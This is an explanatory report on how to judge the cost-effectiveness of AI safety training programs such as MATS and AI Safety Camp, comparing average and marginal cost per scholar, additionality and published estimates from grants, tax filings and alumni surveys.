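# The Cost-Effectiveness of AI Safety Training: Dollars per Scholar and Added Researchers

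## AI safety training programs and the ratio used to judge them

In AI safety training programs, people learn to research the risks of advanced artificial intelligence by working on a project for a few months under a mentor, an experienced researcher who selects and supervises participants. Programs call these participants scholars or, increasingly, fellows. They aim to finish something that others can judge, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Afterwards, they look for a job at a research organization or an AI company, a grant for independent work, or a PhD place.

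Foundations, private donors and AI companies fund AI safety training programs, which range from a few hours a week online to full-time placements with housing and meals. A common measure for comparing them is cost per scholar, which is a program's total spending divided by the number of people it trained. The ratio is easy to compute, but it leaves out how many of those people would have become safety researchers anyway, how good the next scholar will be, and how much research any of them will do.

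### The main programs in 2026

MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest of these programs, according to Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the June–August cohort was its biggest yet, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 scholars and 57 mentors for the cohort a year earlier. The ratio of scholars to mentors fell from about 1.7 to 1.2. This doesn't necessarily mean that each scholar got more supervision, since several mentors may share one project.

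Scholars at MATS work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, most of them in Berkeley and some in London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. Those who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS puts the share who continue at about 75%. Because a scholar may receive three months of support or more than a year, a cost per scholar is hard to interpret without knowing which it covers.

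MATS is highly selective, and mentors do much of the selecting. According to MATS, applicants first choose among broad tracks and pass central tests, then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Mentors interview and rank the applicants they want, and a matching procedure combines their rankings with the applicants' own. MATS likens this to applying to PhD supervisors. An extra place is therefore worth little without a mentor who wants to fill it.

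In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, and added two tracks, one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found or build organizations. Some MATS scholars are therefore not training to be researchers, which complicates any count of researchers per dollar.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totaling about $20.9 million for 2025. About 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, the foundation that has long been its main source of funds. AI companies contribute computing credits on a much smaller scale. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI gave access to its products that MATS valued at $120,000. Dividing 2025 gifts by the number of 2025 scholars would not give the cost per scholar, because a grant received in one year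 may pay for cohorts in the next.

AI Safety Camp, at the other end of the price range, ran its eleventh edition online from January to April 2026, with teams working on projects that the organizers had approved beforehand. *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, a listing in the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, gives 27 projects and an expected 10 hours of work a week. The latest exact head count is for the ninth edition, in 2024, for which the organizers reported 159 participants and a staff of two in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for funds, Remmelt Ellen expected more than 150 people if the 2026 edition grew to 40 projects. The actual number was probably lower, since the edition had only 27.

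The camp's projects are also more varied than MATS's. One team in 2026 set out to test when simple classifiers that monitor AI models fail. Another planned a YouTube channel of short videos about loss of control over AI, and a third looked for organizers for Stop AI, a group that demands a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Ellen describes the camp as part incubator and part talent funnel, and counts new organizations and collaborations among its results, as well as careers.

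AI Safety Camp relies on small donors. Ellen reported that in the twelve months before the appeal, the camp raised $65,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MATS's gifts for 2025 were about 200 times that total. For its twelfth edition, the camp offered donors a one-to-one match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund until the end of March 2026.

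AI companies also run and fund their own fellowships. Anthropic's began with 10 to 15 people for six months, as Rumage reported in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). It now lasts four months, runs several cohorts a year, and includes workstreams outside safety, such as reinforcement learning and economics. Anthropic reports more than 200 scholars since early 2025 but does not give cohort sizes. Its researchers pitch projects, and scholars choose among them. Cohorts were due to start in May, July and autumn 2026. Scholars work full-time, either remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley and London. Anthropic does not sponsor visas, whereas MATS arranges them for scholars who come to the United States. About half of MATS scholars are international.

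In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot program that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Scholars receive a stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and work remotely or from Constellation, the Berkeley research center that also hosts Anthropic's scholars. They get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI did not announce how many scholars it would take.

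Donors do not pay for the company programs, but these programs affect what a donation elsewhere achieves. Anthropic's researchers also mentor at MATS and have their own stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, so the two programs share some supervisors. They also draw similar applicants. Someone MATS rejects may enter the field through Anthropic a few months later, in which case one more place at MATS would have added less than it seemed to.

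### Average cost, marginal cost and additionality

Jay Bailey, who gave AI Safety Camp $1,000, explained the gift in a comment under Ellen's appeal. Bailey wrote that many people seemed to have entered the field through the camp and that it was much cheaper to run than programs like MATS, so it was probably the most cost-effective way to produce AI safety talent. Bailey said this was based on "vibes and not explicit calculation". The conclusion may be right, but a scholar at the camp puts in about 130 hours over three months, compared with 480 for a scholar in a 12-week MATS cohort. A lower cost per scholar could therefore reflect a more efficient program or simply less training.

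Making the calculation explicit takes three quantities.

- **Average cost** is a program's total spending divided by its number of scholars.
- **Marginal cost** is the extra spending needed to train one more scholar, or one more group of a stated size.
- **Additionality** is the share of scholars who become safety researchers because of the program and would not have done so without it.

In this invented example, a program trains 50 scholars for $3 million. It spends $1 million on an office, directors and a selection process, which would cost the same with a few more scholars. The other $2 million covers stipends, housing and computing, at $40,000 per scholar. Of the 50 scholars, 40 later work in safety research, but 20 of them would have done so without the program. A donor offers to pay for ten more scholars, whom the mentors ranked lower and who do less well.

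| | First 50 scholars | Next 10 scholars | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3,000,000 | $400,000 | $3,400,000 |
| Cost per scholar | $60,000 | $40,000 | $56,667 |
| Later work in safety research | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Would have done so anyway | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Added researchers | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Additionality | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| Cost per added researcher | $150,000 | $200,000 | $154,545 |

The last line is cost per scholar divided by additionality. Each new scholar costs a third less than the average, so the expansion lowers the program's overall cost per scholar. But the donor's $400,000 adds fewer researchers per dollar than the earlier money did. This barely shows in the figures for the whole program, because only ten of the sixty scholars are new.

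The example could easily go the other way, because lower-ranked applicants may have fewer other routes into the field. If all five who went on to safety research had needed the program, additionality among the ten would be 50% and each added researcher would cost $80,000. Marginal cost can also exceed average cost, for instance when ten more people would require a second office.

A donor deciding on the next dollar needs the marginal figures because the first 50 scholars will be there whether or not the donor gives. In an appeal for MATS's 2026 programs, for example, Kidd called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and asked new donors to fund its growth, with a third cohort each year and 120 scholars instead of 100 in the summer and winter cohorts. The record of earlier cohorts is only indirect evidence about these additions. The additions also differ from each other, since twenty more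 scholars can share an existing cohort's staff, while a new cohort needs months of additional staff time.

Sometimes the smallest addition a donor can fund is a whole program. Ellen wrote that $15,000 would not pay for a full edition of the camp, and that $40,000 would pay for one with 25 projects. If a donor's gift brings the total over the threshold, it funds an entire edition, and the average cost over that edition is then close to the right marginal figure. The definition includes the words "a group of a stated size" because a marginal cost means little without knowing how large an addition it covers. The figure also depends on which expenses are counted. Kidd put each additional scholar at $40,800, while an older MATS donation page gave about $25,000, excluding staff costs.

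Additionality is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody observes what a scholar would have done without the program. Programs can count how many of their alumni work in the field, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 do. In the invented program, 80% of the first 50 scholars work in the field, which is twice the additionality.

### From a dollar to its value

Even the cost of an added researcher is an intermediate figure, since a donor wants the research and not the job title. The full path from money to value is a product:

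value per dollar = scholars per dollar × added researchers per scholar × research years per added researcher × value per research year

At the margin, the first factor is one divided by marginal cost, and the second is the additionality of the next scholars. The third depends on how long people stay. The donor pays $40,000 per year of research if the two researchers added by the expansion each stay in the field for five years, and $100,000 if they each leave after two. These figures exclude the researchers' salaries, which someone else must pay. The fourth factor covers differences in the work itself. One unit for it is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a year of safety research weighted by the researcher's type and ability and by the relevance of the topic. The result helps a donor choose only when compared with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, for example by paying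 a researcher who needs no training.

This product leaves out two effects. A program may lead people who would have entered the field anyway to start work sooner (acceleration), which adds value that additionality doesn't measure. A gift may also replace money that another funder would have given (funding displacement), in which case it pays for fewer new scholars than its size suggests. That possibility matters for MATS because nearly all of its income comes from a single source.

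Errors in the four factors multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, so a precise cost per scholar is of limited use while the other three factors are guesses.

Estimates of the impact of MATS, the largest program, are still largely guesses. In September 2026, MATS advertised for an analyst to improve them. According to MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), the organization directs tens of millions of dollars toward AI safety research each year, and its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst is to determine the value of the marginal scholar and the marginal mentor, which past research bets were strong or weak, and how fast and in which directions MATS should grow. The measure will be "counterfactual, marginal impact" rather than raw counts of outcomes.

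The listed duties suggest that this work is at an early stage. The analyst must first decide which career and research outcomes to collect and how often, then verify scholars' self-reports, partly through reviews by a random sample of informed evaluators, and gather historical records now spread across the systems for selecting scholars and mentors. Analyses to guide admissions, mentor selection and growth come later. The organization's admission that it measures its results poorly is probably accurate. Employers have some reason to exaggerate the problem a new employee will solve, but an organization that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

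Outsiders have not filled the gap. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of such programs, lists questions that its data could help answer. It treats some as straightforward, such as how many alumni remain in the field after one, two or three years. It calls the counterfactual question the "Golden Egg" but offers no method for answering it.

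## What one more scholar costs

A program's cost should be easier to measure than its effect on careers, because programs keep invoices and payrolls but have no record of the careers their scholars would otherwise have had. But estimates for MATS alone range from about $20,000 to more than $60,000 per scholar. They differ because some are average costs and others are the cost of adding one more scholar, they count different expenses, and prices have risen quickly since 2023.

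### A cost function

Some of a program's costs, such as directors' salaries, accounting and the system for selecting applicants, stay the same however many scholars attend. Stipends, computing, housing, meals and travel rise with every scholar. Other costs rise in steps. The program has to hire another research manager when the current ones can't take on more scholars, and it needs more space when its office fills up. A site in a new city needs a lease and staff before its first scholar arrives.

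For n scholars at one site, the total cost is

C(n) = F + v × n + s × ⌈n ÷ g⌉

where F is the fixed cost, v is the cost that each scholar adds, g is the number of scholars one research manager can support, and s is the cost of each such group. The half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number", on the assumption that the program hires whole managers.

A hypothetical program has fixed costs of $2 million, plus $30,000 per scholar and $150,000 per group of ten. Training 100 scholars costs $2 million + $3 million + $1.5 million = $6.5 million, or an average of $65,000 per scholar. The cost of adding more depends on how many join and whether they go into existing groups or new ones.

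| Addition to the first 100 | Extra spending | Cost per added scholar | New average for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scholar, in a spare place | $30,000 | $30,000 | $64,653 |
| One scholar, with a new manager | $180,000 | $180,000 | $66,139 |
| Ten scholars, with a new manager | $450,000 | $45,000 | $63,182 |
| Thirty scholars, at a new site | $2,350,000 | $78,333 | $68,077 |

One more scholar costs $30,000 if an existing manager can take an eleventh person, and $180,000 if the program hires a manager for that scholar alone. Programs avoid the higher cost by adding scholars in groups. The thirty scholars at the new site need three managers and $1 million in new fixed costs, so each costs about $78,000, well above the old average.

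Each further group of ten scholars at the new site costs $45,000 per scholar, which brings the site's average down to $65,000 at 50 scholars, the same as at the original site. If the new site does grow, whoever pays to open it makes later places cheaper for other donors.

MATS has taken several such steps. Its appeal on Manifund described eight full-time staff, when its twice-yearly cohorts had about 60 scholars. MATS's *Head of People* (2026), an advertisement for its first human resources manager, says that by May 2026 it had about 45 employees in Berkeley and London and expected to pass 90 within a year. It was also hiring a chief operating officer and a recruiting lead, and setting up a British subsidiary. MATS would not need any of this to add one scholar, but it probably would to add a few hundred.

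*Program Talent Manager*, another MATS job advertisement, gives the planned intake as at least three cohorts a year, each with at least 100 scholars. On these figures, MATS has gone from about 15 scholars a year per employee to about 7. If an employee costs $150,000 a year, near the bottom of the salary ranges MATS offered for an impact analyst and a head of people, staff cost $22,500 per scholar with 300 scholars a year. With 90 employees and the same intake, they would cost $45,000 per scholar. The main program's share is smaller because some of these employees run the funded extension. Still, staff costs are fixed only for a donor who pays for one place, and they rise for a foundation that pays for years of growth.

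### Stipends and computing allowances

The stipend and the computing allowance are the best-documented parts of v because programs publish what they offer scholars. In summer 2026, MATS gave each scholar a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks. According to MATS, scholars in the ten-week autumn cohort received $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $8,000 a month for computing, or up to $16,000 in technical tracks.

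Anthropic pays its scholars more. Business Today reported in May 2026 that those in the United States receive $3,850 a week for four months and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend is £2,310 a week in Britain and CAD 4,300 a week in Canada.

| Program | Stipend | Computing | Total | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 | $2,250 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | about $11,500 | about $18,500 | about $30,000 | about $3,000 |
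| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | $19,200 | up to $24,000 | up to $43,200 | up to $3,600 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | $19,200 | up to $48,000 | up to $67,200 | up to $5,600 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | about $67,000 | about $60,000 | about $127,000 | about $7,300 |

None of these totals includes staff, offices or mentors. MATS also gives its scholars housing, meals and travel, which the table leaves out. Anthropic's larger stipend presumably has to cover rent and food.

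MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The winter 2027 stipend works out to $40 an hour again, assuming a 40-hour week. The computing allowance for a technical scholar has changed far more, rising from $4,000 a month in summer 2026 to as much as $16,000 a month in winter 2027, when it can be two and a half times the stipend.

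Scholars may spend less than that, since the winter figures are ceilings. AI companies also donate some of the computing, but not much. MATS valued Google's credits of November 2025 at $100,000. Together with the $120,000 from OpenAI, that is less than $1,000 per scholar at 300 scholars a year. Unlike rent, computing money buys research directly, so a program with a large computing allowance costs more per scholar but may not cost more per result.

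Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional scholar in 2026 fits the summer terms. Subtracting $27,000 for the stipend and computing leaves $13,800, or $1,150 a week, for housing, meals, travel and other costs. Adding the same $13,800 to the winter 2027 terms brings the total to as much as $57,000 for a non-technical scholar and $81,000 for a technical one. If technical scholars use most of their computing allowance, $40,800 is already far too low for them, and a week at MATS costs almost as much as a week at Anthropic.

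### Published figures for a MATS scholar

In its appeal on Manifund, MATS put the cost of taking one scholar through the whole program at about $35,000, excluding staff time. The figure probably dates from the second half of 2023. The appeal has no exact date, but MATS described a cohort of 60 as its most recent, and Rocket and colleagues counted 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24.

In a later update on the same page, Kidd reported that donations through Manifund had paid for 8.5 additional scholars that winter at $22,400 each, about $190,000 in all. Kidd calculated this cost after the program, so it is better evidence than a forecast. For summer 2024, Kidd expected the next scholars to cost $24,400 each.

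A 2024 forum comment implies nearly the same cost, $20,000 to $25,000. The commenter, who evidently worked at MATS, was commenting on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which used $100,000 as the rough value of one added researcher. The comment put this at about four to five times the cost of adding one scholar to a cohort. This only weakly confirms Kidd's figures, since both presumably come from the same accounts.

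Late in 2024, Kidd asked for donations toward the summer 2025 cohort at $35,000 per scholar, which was the cost of adding one. The figure in the older appeal was also $35,000, but it was an average that left out staff time.

| Figure | Date | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 (Manifund) | about 2023 | Average cost | Staff time |
| $22,400 (Manifund) | winter 2023–24 | Marginal cost, calculated afterwards | Probably staff time |
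| $24,400 (Manifund) | summer 2024 | Marginal cost, forecast | Probably staff time |
| $20,000–25,000 (*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*) | 2024 | Marginal cost | Earlier learning that others paid for |
| $35,000 (Kidd) | summer 2025 | Marginal cost, forecast | Not stated |
| $40,800 (Kidd's later appeal) | 2026 | Marginal cost, forecast | Extensions, new sites and probably most staff |

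The marginal cost that MATS quotes has thus risen by about 80% since the winter of 2023–24. Little of the increase comes from stipends, since MATS says scholars received $12,000 in the winter of 2024–25, only $3,000 less than in summer 2026. Two more weeks of housing and meals would add some cost, and larger computing budgets probably account for much of the rest. Kidd may also count more expenses than before.

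All of these figures come from MATS or people close to it, mostly in fundraising appeals, where a low cost per scholar helps. They are probably accurate for adding a few scholars to a cohort that already has its staff and office, but they would mislead a donor who wanted to know the cost of a new cohort.

At the other extreme, $40,000 would pay for an AI Safety Camp edition with 25 projects. That is about $430 per participant, assuming just under four people per project, the ratio the organizers expected for 2026. The camp's cost per new researcher also depends on how many participants go on to work in the field.

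### Average cost from grants and tax filings

No current budget for MATS is public. MATS lists the gifts it receives, and its tax filings give yearly totals, but neither shows how much it spends on each cohort. The closest available estimate of the cost per scholar is the grant money divided by the number of scholars it funded.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears to have made two sets of grants for MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. It gave $2,641,368 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handled MATS's finances until 2024. It also gave $732,631 to AI Safety Support, a charity that helped run the program, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The total is $3.37 million for 63 scholars, or about $54,000 each. The true average may be lower, because MATS wrote on Manifund that a recent Open Philanthropy grant covered twelve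 months of running costs, which may include part of the next cohort.

The next two cohorts ran in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3,382,029 for MATS itself, and Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support another $2,381,609 for the same cohorts. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists a further $660,000 in December 2024 for the winter cohort's research expenses. These grants total $6.42 million.

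The number of scholars in those two cohorts has to be calculated by subtraction. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 scholars to date. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles data on AI safety organizations, lists 213 for the first five programs and 98 for the eighth, in summer 2025. That leaves about 135 for the sixth and seventh cohorts, for an average of about $48,000 per scholar. If MATS counted each person only once, even those who attended twice, the two cohorts had more than 135 places. With 170 places, the average would be $38,000 per place.

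The cost per scholar could instead be higher, because in 2024 MATS also received $1.5 million from BERI and about $700,000 from Founders Pledge, the Foresight Institute and smaller donors. If all of that money went to these two cohorts, the average for their 135 scholars was $64,000. Counting only Open Philanthropy's direct grants to MATS gives about $30,000 per scholar, but this leaves out the stipends, which AI Safety Support paid.

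MATS's tax filing for 2024 leaves out the same stipends. It shows expenses of $2,926,442 and no grants paid out, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data. That comes to about $22,500 for each of the roughly 130 scholars in that year's two cohorts. Adding the $12,000 stipend brings the figure to $34,500, which still excludes whatever BERI and AI Safety Support spent on anything besides stipends.

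The filing is more useful for showing how MATS spent its money. Pay and benefits were 44% of the total, so the $35,000 figure on Manifund left out what was probably MATS's largest expense. Management and general costs were $710,608, which is a rough lower bound on F. MATS assigned $1.19 million to the main program and $1.02 million to programs and events for alumni, which may include the extension. Revenue was $6.3 million, more than twice the expenses, because MATS had already received money for later cohorts.

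The main grant for the larger cohorts since 2025 is $23,648,000 over two years, made in May 2025 and listed in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. The amount is credible because MATS reports a payment of almost exactly half of it that July. Dividing one year's half of the grant among two cohorts of about 100 scholars each gives $59,000 per scholar. MATS also received $9 million from other gifts that year. Including all of it would raise the figure to about $104,000, but that money also pays for extensions and later cohorts.

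A reasonable range for the main program is therefore $50,000 to $60,000 per scholar, with a wide margin of error. MATS's quoted marginal cost was about 40% of the average in the winter of 2023–24 and is about 70% of the estimate for 2025–26. In the invented program, the ratios are 46% for a spare place and 69% for a group of ten. A donor who adds a few scholars to a cohort can start from Kidd's $40,800, adjusted for the newer computing terms. $60,000 is a safer starting point for a funder that pays for a new cohort or office, and the first scholars at a new site may cost more.

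### Costs outside the budget

The largest omission is the funded extension. MATS reports accepting roughly 80% of the scholars who applied for one in recent cohorts. About 75% of all scholars continue, so nearly all of them must have applied. The extension is therefore almost a standard second part of the program, and MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026) puts its size at about 80 scholars per six-month cohort.

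Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists $2,321,550 for extensions after the winter 2024–25 cohort. If that cohort had about 68 scholars and three quarters continued, each extension cost about $45,000. According to Longterm Wiki, AI Safety Support received an earlier grant of $709,567 in October 2024 so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue, which is at least $71,000 per person. Six months of stipend and computing at the summer 2026 rates would cost $54,000, not counting housing or staff.

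If an extension costs $45,000 and a scholar has a 75% chance of continuing, admitting one more scholar adds an expected later cost of about $34,000, which brings Kidd's $40,800 to roughly $75,000. The extension also produces research, often more than the first three months did, so an estimate should count both its cost and its results or neither. Comparing the $40,800 cost of a place with what alumni achieved after a year of support understates the cost of those results by nearly half.

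Mentors' time is harder to price. MATS promises scholars at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two to three hours is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, one of the groups that take scholars. Over 12 weeks, that is 12 to 36 hours per scholar, or $2,400 to $7,200 at an assumed $200 an hour, not counting the time mentors spend reading applications and interviewing. The $200 rate could be too low, since MATS has described mentors as short of time, and an hour with a scholar may displace an hour of research by someone unusually good at it.

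But mentors also benefit. MATS wrote on Manifund that scholars often make good research assistants and future hires. Neel Nanda, a frequent mentor, commented there that mentoring through MATS had significantly increased the impact of both mentor and scholars. If a mentor gets more research done with a scholar's help than without it, the scholar saves the mentor more time than they take. Nanda's experience may not be typical, since mentors who found the work a poor use of their time are less likely to return or to write in support of a fundraiser. The net effect on time also varies from mentor to mentor, and the one who supervises an additional scholar could be less busy or less practiced than the rest.

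Applicants who don't get in also spend time applying. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 519 reached a work test, an interview or a similar step, and 126 received offers. MATS told applicants for the autumn cohort to expect the first form to take an hour or two, and it says the coding test for winter 2027 takes three to five hours. If each application took 1.5 hours and each test or interview stage took four more, the people without offers spent about 4,700 hours in total, or 37 hours per offer. At $50 an hour, that is about $1,900 per offer. Applications to individual mentors would add to this.

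This cost counts toward the average cost per scholar but adds very little to the cost of one more scholar. Ten more places would let in a few applicants who would otherwise be rejected, without drawing many new ones. A third cohort each year would add more, because it would bring another round of applications, although MATS lets returning applicants reuse their earlier forms.

Scholars also arrive with training that someone else has paid for. Another reader of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, replying to the comment about the cost of enlarging a cohort, pointed out that most MATS scholars had already spent dozens to hundreds of hours on existing material or taken part in other community programs. The cost of producing a researcher from scratch therefore includes earlier courses, reading groups and camps, both for the scholars and for people who never reached MATS.

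Whether a donor should count the cost of candidates' earlier preparation depends on how many scholars the donor wants to add. Candidates for one extra place next summer have already done their reading, so the donor's decision won't change what it cost. A funder that wants to double the number of scholars over several years can't rely on the same pool, and may have to pay for more introductory courses as well.

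## How many scholars become researchers who otherwise would not have

Dividing the cost per scholar by additionality gives the cost of an added researcher. Additionality in turn depends on how far the program raises a scholar's chance of becoming a researcher:

cost per added researcher = c ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

Here c is the cost per scholar, p₁ is the chance that a scholar becomes a safety researcher after the program, and p₀ is the chance that the same person would have become one without it. The difference p₁ − p₀ equals additionality if the program deters nobody from becoming a safety researcher. If some scholars discover that they dislike research and give up that career, the difference is the net gain, which is additionality minus the share of scholars lost.

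Training 100 scholars at $50,000 each costs $5 million. If 80 of them later work in the field, but 65 would have done so anyway, the program has added 15 researchers at about $333,000 each. Dividing the $5 million by all 80 gives $62,500, less than a fifth of the cost per added researcher.

| In the field without the program (p₀) | Added researchers per 100 scholars | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
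| 0% | 80 | $62,500 |
| 40% | 40 | $125,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $250,000 |
| 65% | 15 | $333,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $500,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $1,000,000 |

The cost per added researcher rises steeply as p₀ approaches p₁. Raising p₀ from 40% to 45% adds about $18,000, but raising it from 65% to 70% adds $167,000, more than three times the cost of training a scholar. A small error in p₀ therefore matters most for programs that select people already close to the field. Estimates of p₀ have to come from people who did not attend or from alumni's beliefs about whether they would have become researchers anyway.

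### Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp

Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The camp's organizers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 for the assessment. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published the results in January 2024 and disclosed a conflict of interest: Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organizers commented on the report before publication.

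Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants in the camp's fourth, fifth and sixth editions. All three ran online, long enough ago for later research to have appeared. They found 21 people who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or anything that grew from it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

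| Participants in the fourth to sixth editions | Number out of 101 |
|---|---|
| Any writing on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 |
| Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48 |
| First publication after the camp | 21 |
| First publication after the camp, and no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 |

Counting all alumni with publications would have given 48 successes, six times the final estimate of 8. That estimate could still be too high, because people who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety and some would have started research without it. It could also be too low, because it excludes machine learning researchers whom the camp drew into safety, along with everyone else who already had research experience, and because a search for publications misses people who went into policy, engineering or running organizations.

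Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all editions and received 24 replies, from about a tenth of attendees. Four respondents, or 17%, called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (the text gives five elsewhere). Eight more called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. The pivotal group included Leech, a director of the firm doing the study. People with strong opinions are also more likely to answer. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who did not reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

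From this evidence, Holton and Yagudin estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants become researchers who otherwise would not have. With eight cases among 101 people, chance alone produces a 70% range of roughly 6–11%, so their range leaves almost no room for the larger doubt about whether those eight would have become researchers without the camp. In the estimate's favor, Holton had expected to find virtually no true career changes and was surprised by the number.

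To turn the rate into a cost, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000.

| Case | Yearly budget | Participants who become added researchers | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| Middle, low budget | $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 |
| Middle, high budget | $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
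| Pessimistic | $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |

The $12,000 to $30,000 range in their summary comes from the two middle cases. The estimates in the table differ mostly because the budget varies by a factor of five, while the conversion rate varies by a factor of two. At the more recent cost of about $430 per participant, the same conversion rates would give $4,300 to $8,600 per added researcher. But those rates come from smaller editions several years ago, and a camp that spends less on each participant may convert fewer of them.

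### The "50x cheaper" exchange

AI Safety Camp quoted the range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher in an appeal for funds during its ninth edition. The discussion that followed included a remark that the camp was "probably about ~50x cheaper than MATS". This confused a reader, who multiplied the camp's figures by 50, got $600,000 to $1.5 million for a new researcher from MATS, and asked whether the ratio could be right.

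The reply was that the ratio probably referred to the cost per participant. The camp spent $600 to $3,000 on each participant. Fifty times that is $30,000 to $150,000, a range that includes the reply's guess of about $50,000 per MATS scholar.

Multiplying the camp's cost per new researcher by 50 is correct only if the two programs have the same additionality. At $50,000 per scholar, a cost of $600,000 to $1.5 million per added researcher would mean that 3–8% of MATS scholars are added researchers. If the share were 15%, as in the example above, MATS would cost about 11 to 28 times as much per added researcher as the camp.

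Even with 100% additionality, MATS would cost $50,000 per added researcher, more than the camp in its middle cases. But this comparison treats all added researchers as equal and gives the camp full credit for people who needed further training. It also leaves out acceleration, which MATS described in a comment on the study as a large part of its impact.

### Alumni surveys and the 80% figure

MATS's 2024 alumni survey drew 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Among all alumni surveyed, the share could range from 36%, if every non-respondent would have answered no, to 90%, if every one would have answered yes.

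The wording weakens the result further, because someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a paper depended on MATS can honestly answer "possibly". And a scholar whose paper would not exist without MATS might still have become a researcher and written a different one elsewhere.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters calls this possibly the most significant finding, because people that motivated are the most likely to find their own way into the field. That is plausible, but someone may also be willing to work unpaid at MATS because no other route offers a comparable mentor, in which case the program matters more to them than to most. The finding suggests that some scholars would have come for less money, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have become researchers without MATS.

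A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. MATS warns that answering was voluntary, that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented, and that respondents' views of how MATS affected them are "not a controlled estimate".

Data from public profiles doesn't depend on who answers a survey. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay compiled the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people in AI governance. About 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. Clay made this estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of safety work. The dataset omits people who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and they may be the ones who left the field. About 11% of the people in the dataset went on to another fellowship, so some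 of the 80% may have been in training rather than in a job.

Even a perfectly measured 80% would not show how many scholars entered the field because of the program. A program could reach 80% by admitting people who each already had an 80% chance of entering the field and teaching them nothing, or by admitting people with a 20% chance and training them very well. The figure does limit additionality to at most 80%, so at $50,000 per scholar, an added researcher costs at least $62,500.

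At a selective program, p₀ is probably well above zero. MATS wrote in 2023 that it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety discussion groups, courses and job boards, and that it required scholars to know the material of an introductory safety course. Its median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. People like this have the motivation and skills to enter the field by other routes. But those routes may be slow or closed, so a strong application alone doesn't show that p₀ is high.

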